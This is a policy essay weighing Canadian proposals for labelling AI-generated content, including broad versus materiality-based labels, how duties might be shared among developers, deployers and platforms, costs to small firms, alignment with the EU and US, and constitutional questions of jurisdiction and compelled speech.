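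The argument resembles the one for country-of-origin labels on food. A shopper may prefer Canadian maple syrup even if American syrup tastes the same, but can act on that preference only if the label shows the syrup's origin. Similarly, a listener may want to support human musicians.

That is a good argument for labelling songs, films and novels, but a much weaker one for labelling a library's AI-drawn poster about opening hours. The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage would label both, because its recommendation also covers public institutions, broadcasters and platforms. The committee held seven meetings on the creative industries and heard 43 witnesses, whose evidence supports labels in the arts better than a rule for every sector.

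The MPs also recommended that the government "regulate the harmful outcomes of AI, not the technology itself". A compulsory label on a harmless poster regulates the technology. Treating artists' lost income as the harm could reconcile the two recommendations, but then the library poster causes harm only if the library would otherwise have hired an illustrator.

Labels might not protect artists' income. Listeners who like a song and don't care who made it won't go back to human musicians because of a label. A crude label could also hurt a singer who used AI for one instrument, which is presumably why the committee wanted to distinguish such work from songs made entirely by AI.

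Supporters of broad labelling can also cite the implied truth effect, in which people trust unlabelled content more when platforms label only some AI content. A universal rule would not fully solve this, because some people would ignore it. If every honest advertiser labelled AI videos, viewers might be more inclined to trust unlabelled ones, including scammers' fakes.

### Why label only what could mislead?

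The CBA would require disclosure only when the use of AI "materially affects people's ability to trust what they see", as CBA National Magazine puts it. An accurate fire evacuation map drawn with AI would then need no label, but a convincing fake picture of the fire would. Readers would see fewer notices, and accurate material would lose less credibility from being labelled.

The CBA's test is close to Bill C-34's definition of synthetic content, but isn't limited to images and sound. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to write a review from an invented customer. The CBA's test would require disclosure if readers would reasonably take the review as a real customer's experience, but C-34 wouldn't, because it excludes written text. If a real customer wrote the review and used a chatbot to fix the spelling, neither would require a label.

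The drawback is that somebody has to decide what people would reasonably believe. Two moderators could disagree about the deadpan clip of Mark Carney banning cars, and a platform with a billion posts can't discuss each one. A company that marks everything its AI generator produces doesn't have to make that decision.

Context can also change after a video is released. A film studio could release an AI-made trailer in which Vancouver burns, and nobody would take it for news. But if somebody posted ten seconds of it during a real fire, residents might mistake it for news footage. The studio had no reason to label the scene visibly, but a hidden mark could still help the platform identify the clip.

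The EU example narrows the dispute, because generator companies could put hidden marks on nearly everything while viewers saw labels on much less. The CBA supports interoperable international standards, which such a system would need. The Heritage committee would still disagree, because it wants visible labels on all fully synthetic content.

The CBA also prefers tiered labels to a single "contains AI" tag. Tiers would solve part of Meta's problem by telling viewers whether AI generated a picture, altered it or helped in some minor way. But with more tiers, platforms need more information about a file's history, and that information is often lost when somebody saves or uploads the file.

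Some groups want more effort to go into marking authentic content. OpenMedia wants Ottawa to promote the voluntary C2PA standard for material that AI didn't make. A roundtable organised by the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University proposed a Canadian code of practice for media provenance, with systems that everyone could use and C2PA as one possible technology. Marking authentic content would help a photographer who wants to prove where a picture came from, but it could hurt a freelancer with an old camera if editors began to treat unsigned pictures as suspect.

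### Who should have to add the mark?

ISED asked who in the chain should be responsible for marking content. Each party knows something the others don't and has a different kind of control over what viewers see.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | Where a duty on it alone would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That its own system made or changed the content | Whether the output has a durable mark | People can remove marks or run a modified copy of the model, and the developer can't foresee how they will use the output |
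| Deployer | Why it used AI and who the audience is | The finished product and any notice on it | Scammers won't comply, and a firm may not know what a supplier's tool changed |
| Platform | How widely a post is spreading, but often not how somebody made it | The label beside the post, its reach and whether metadata survives | Unmarked fakes get through, and so do calls, emails and content on other websites |
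| Uploading user | How they made the content and what they want viewers to believe, unless they are reposting it | The caption and the choice of tool | Dishonest users lie, and people who repost may not know the origin |

The person who makes a fake knows the most about it, but has little reason to disclose it if they want to deceive people. A platform has no comparable reason to lie about where a user's video came from, but it may have to guess the source.

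The information needed to label an image may be divided among several parties. Suppose a real estate agent in Halifax uses an app to add AI-made furniture to photographs of an empty house, and the app also paints over a damp patch on the wall. The developer of the underlying image model can mark the picture as AI-edited but doesn't know it will be used to sell a house. The company behind the app does know, and could add the words "virtually staged". Only the agent knows about the damp patch. The listing website can display whatever information it receives from the others.

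If only the developer had a duty, buyers could learn that AI had changed the picture but not that the wall was damp. If only the agent had a duty, disclosure would depend on the agent's honesty. Bill C-34 probably wouldn't help, since a property listing site is unlikely to count as a regulated social media service.

ISED notes that the organisations involved in an AI product may see only part of what the others have done. This is a practical reason to make them pass information along. The developer would add a mark, the app company would keep it, and the website would read it and show a notice. The Heritage committee also leaned towards shared duties, asking for guidelines on the responsibilities of producers, broadcasters and "technical intermediaries".

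During hearings on Bill C-27, an earlier bill that included AI rules and never became law, performers' representatives said that developers and deployers must act to reduce the harm their technology could do. They described manipulated material that was online for two years before the actor in it found out, according to openparliament.ca. An actor can't ask a website to label or remove a fake they don't know about, so a system that relies on complaints protects actors poorly.

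Research available in early 2025 also gave little reason to rely on platforms alone. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) concluded that social media companies' approach to labelling wasn't working. The 2026 audits show improvement since then, but platforms still miss many AI-made files even when the marks are intact.

When companies share the duties, each can blame another for a missing label. A regulator could often find the cause by generating a picture, checking the file for a mark and uploading it to the platform. The developer would have to explain a missing mark, and the platform would have to explain why a file with a readable mark appeared without a label.

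### Would small firms bear the cost?

The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) told clients that the consultation might affect organisations that buy and use AI as well as those that develop it, and urged them to help shape the government's approach "before it is shaped for them". The firm sells advice on such rules, but it is right that they could affect many businesses. Statistics Canada found that 19.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2 percent a year earlier.

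Many of those businesses don't publish AI-made content, so a labelling duty on deployers would affect fewer than one in five, though still far more companies than a duty on developers would. A bakery in Moncton that makes its flyers with an AI tool could add a line of small print at no cost. The owner would find it harder to work out whether a retouched photograph of a cake counts, and what happens if they get it wrong.

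Business groups made a similar argument about Bill C-27. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted AI regulation to be "risk-based and proportionate" and to focus on the most sensitive uses. It complained that the government's list of high-impact uses was not tied to actual harms or a threshold of seriousness. A technology industry witness warned MPs that onerous requirements for low-impact systems would restrict how Canadian businesses use AI (openparliament.ca). Both objections apply to a compulsory notice on every flyer, though neither the Chamber nor the witness was discussing labels.

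They apply much less to hidden marks. If the developer's software adds the mark automatically, the bakery doesn't have to do anything or consult a lawyer.

A start-up that builds its own image generator would have to pay for a watermark, a detector and someone to maintain them. But if Parliament exempted small developers, it would leave out many of the generators where a rule would change the most, because the little-known apps tested in early 2025 were much less likely to mark their output than the big companies were. Free tools and a longer deadline would help small developers without creating that gap.

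### Should Canada follow Europe or the United States?

Canadians who have commented on EU rules tend to like some and reject others. Business groups often want lighter regulation than Europe's, but in 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce said the EU's AI Act had a clearer structure than Bill C-27 for deciding which systems were high-impact.

Creators were also selective about which EU rules they wanted. At the Heritage committee, Maryse Beaulieu of Copibec, which manages authors' copyrights, pointed out that the AI Act makes developers disclose information about their training data, a requirement that creators want in Canada. Most witnesses opposed another European rule, which lets AI companies copy works for training unless the owner opts out. Geist favoured a similar rule because he thought it would keep Canada competitive. None of this was about labels, but it suggests that no one consistently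 wants Canada to follow the EU.

Compatibility is the best reason for Canada to borrow labelling rules from other jurisdictions, and the CBA's call for interoperable standards is consistent with this. Canada could accept marks that meet European or Californian requirements and still make its own choice about visible labels.

The United States has no general federal labelling law. The US Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Brian Schatz, would require providers of generative AI systems to disclose covered AI-generated content. Congress may not pass it, but if Canada put a duty on developers, the duty would fall on the same party as in this bill, California and the EU.

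Trade is a reason for caution about a marking law. Most of the large developers are American, and in June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The US government could object to a marking law too, but the objection would be harder to defend if Canada required only the marks those companies already have to add in California.

### Can Ottawa make the rule?

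Provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which includes most consumer protection and local business. Parliament can regulate telecommunications, pass criminal law, and regulate trade that affects the country as a whole. Rules on deepfake labels would involve all of these subjects, so either level of government could object to what the other does.

In 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld part of federal competition law under the federal trade power, but in 2011 it advised that a proposed national securities act exceeded that power because it went too far into the daily regulation of an industry that provinces already supervised. A federal duty on AI generators offered across the country looks more like the competition law. Another problem with the Heritage committee's broad recommendation is that a rule covering the posters of every bakery, museum and library looks more like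 the securities act.

Leaving everything to the provinces could create inconsistent rules for online content, which crosses provincial borders as soon as someone posts it. Saskatchewan's bill on deceptive AI would require some people to disclose their use of it. If other provinces adopted different definitions, a Regina company that advertised across the Prairies might need a label in one province but not in another.

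### Is a compulsory label compelled speech?

Freedom of expression includes some protection against being forced to speak. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* calls the bill the government's "latest attempt to regulate speech online" and says the new commissioners would police what Canadians say. That objection concerns C-34's duties on harmful content, but a labelling law could also force artists to attach words they think misdescribe their work.

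The courts have accepted some compelled statements. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld an order that an employer give a dismissed worker a reference letter containing specified facts. In 1995 it struck down compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets, partly because the companies couldn't attribute the warnings to the government. In 2007 it upheld the replacement warnings, which were attributed to the government.

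The label "AI-generated", where true, is a fact like those in the letter and should be fairly easy to defend, whereas "This image may mislead you" is closer to an opinion. In the American label experiments, wording that combined the two reduced belief in misleading posts the most, so the most effective label may also be the hardest to make people put on their own work.

It matters who a warning label appears to come from. A law that makes a satirist write "this may mislead you" across a parody forces the satirist to speak against their own joke. If the platform shows the notice under its own name instead, viewers can see that the satirist didn't write it. The platform could then complain that the law compels its speech, but it would be describing someone else's post in the regulator's words, and it could say so.
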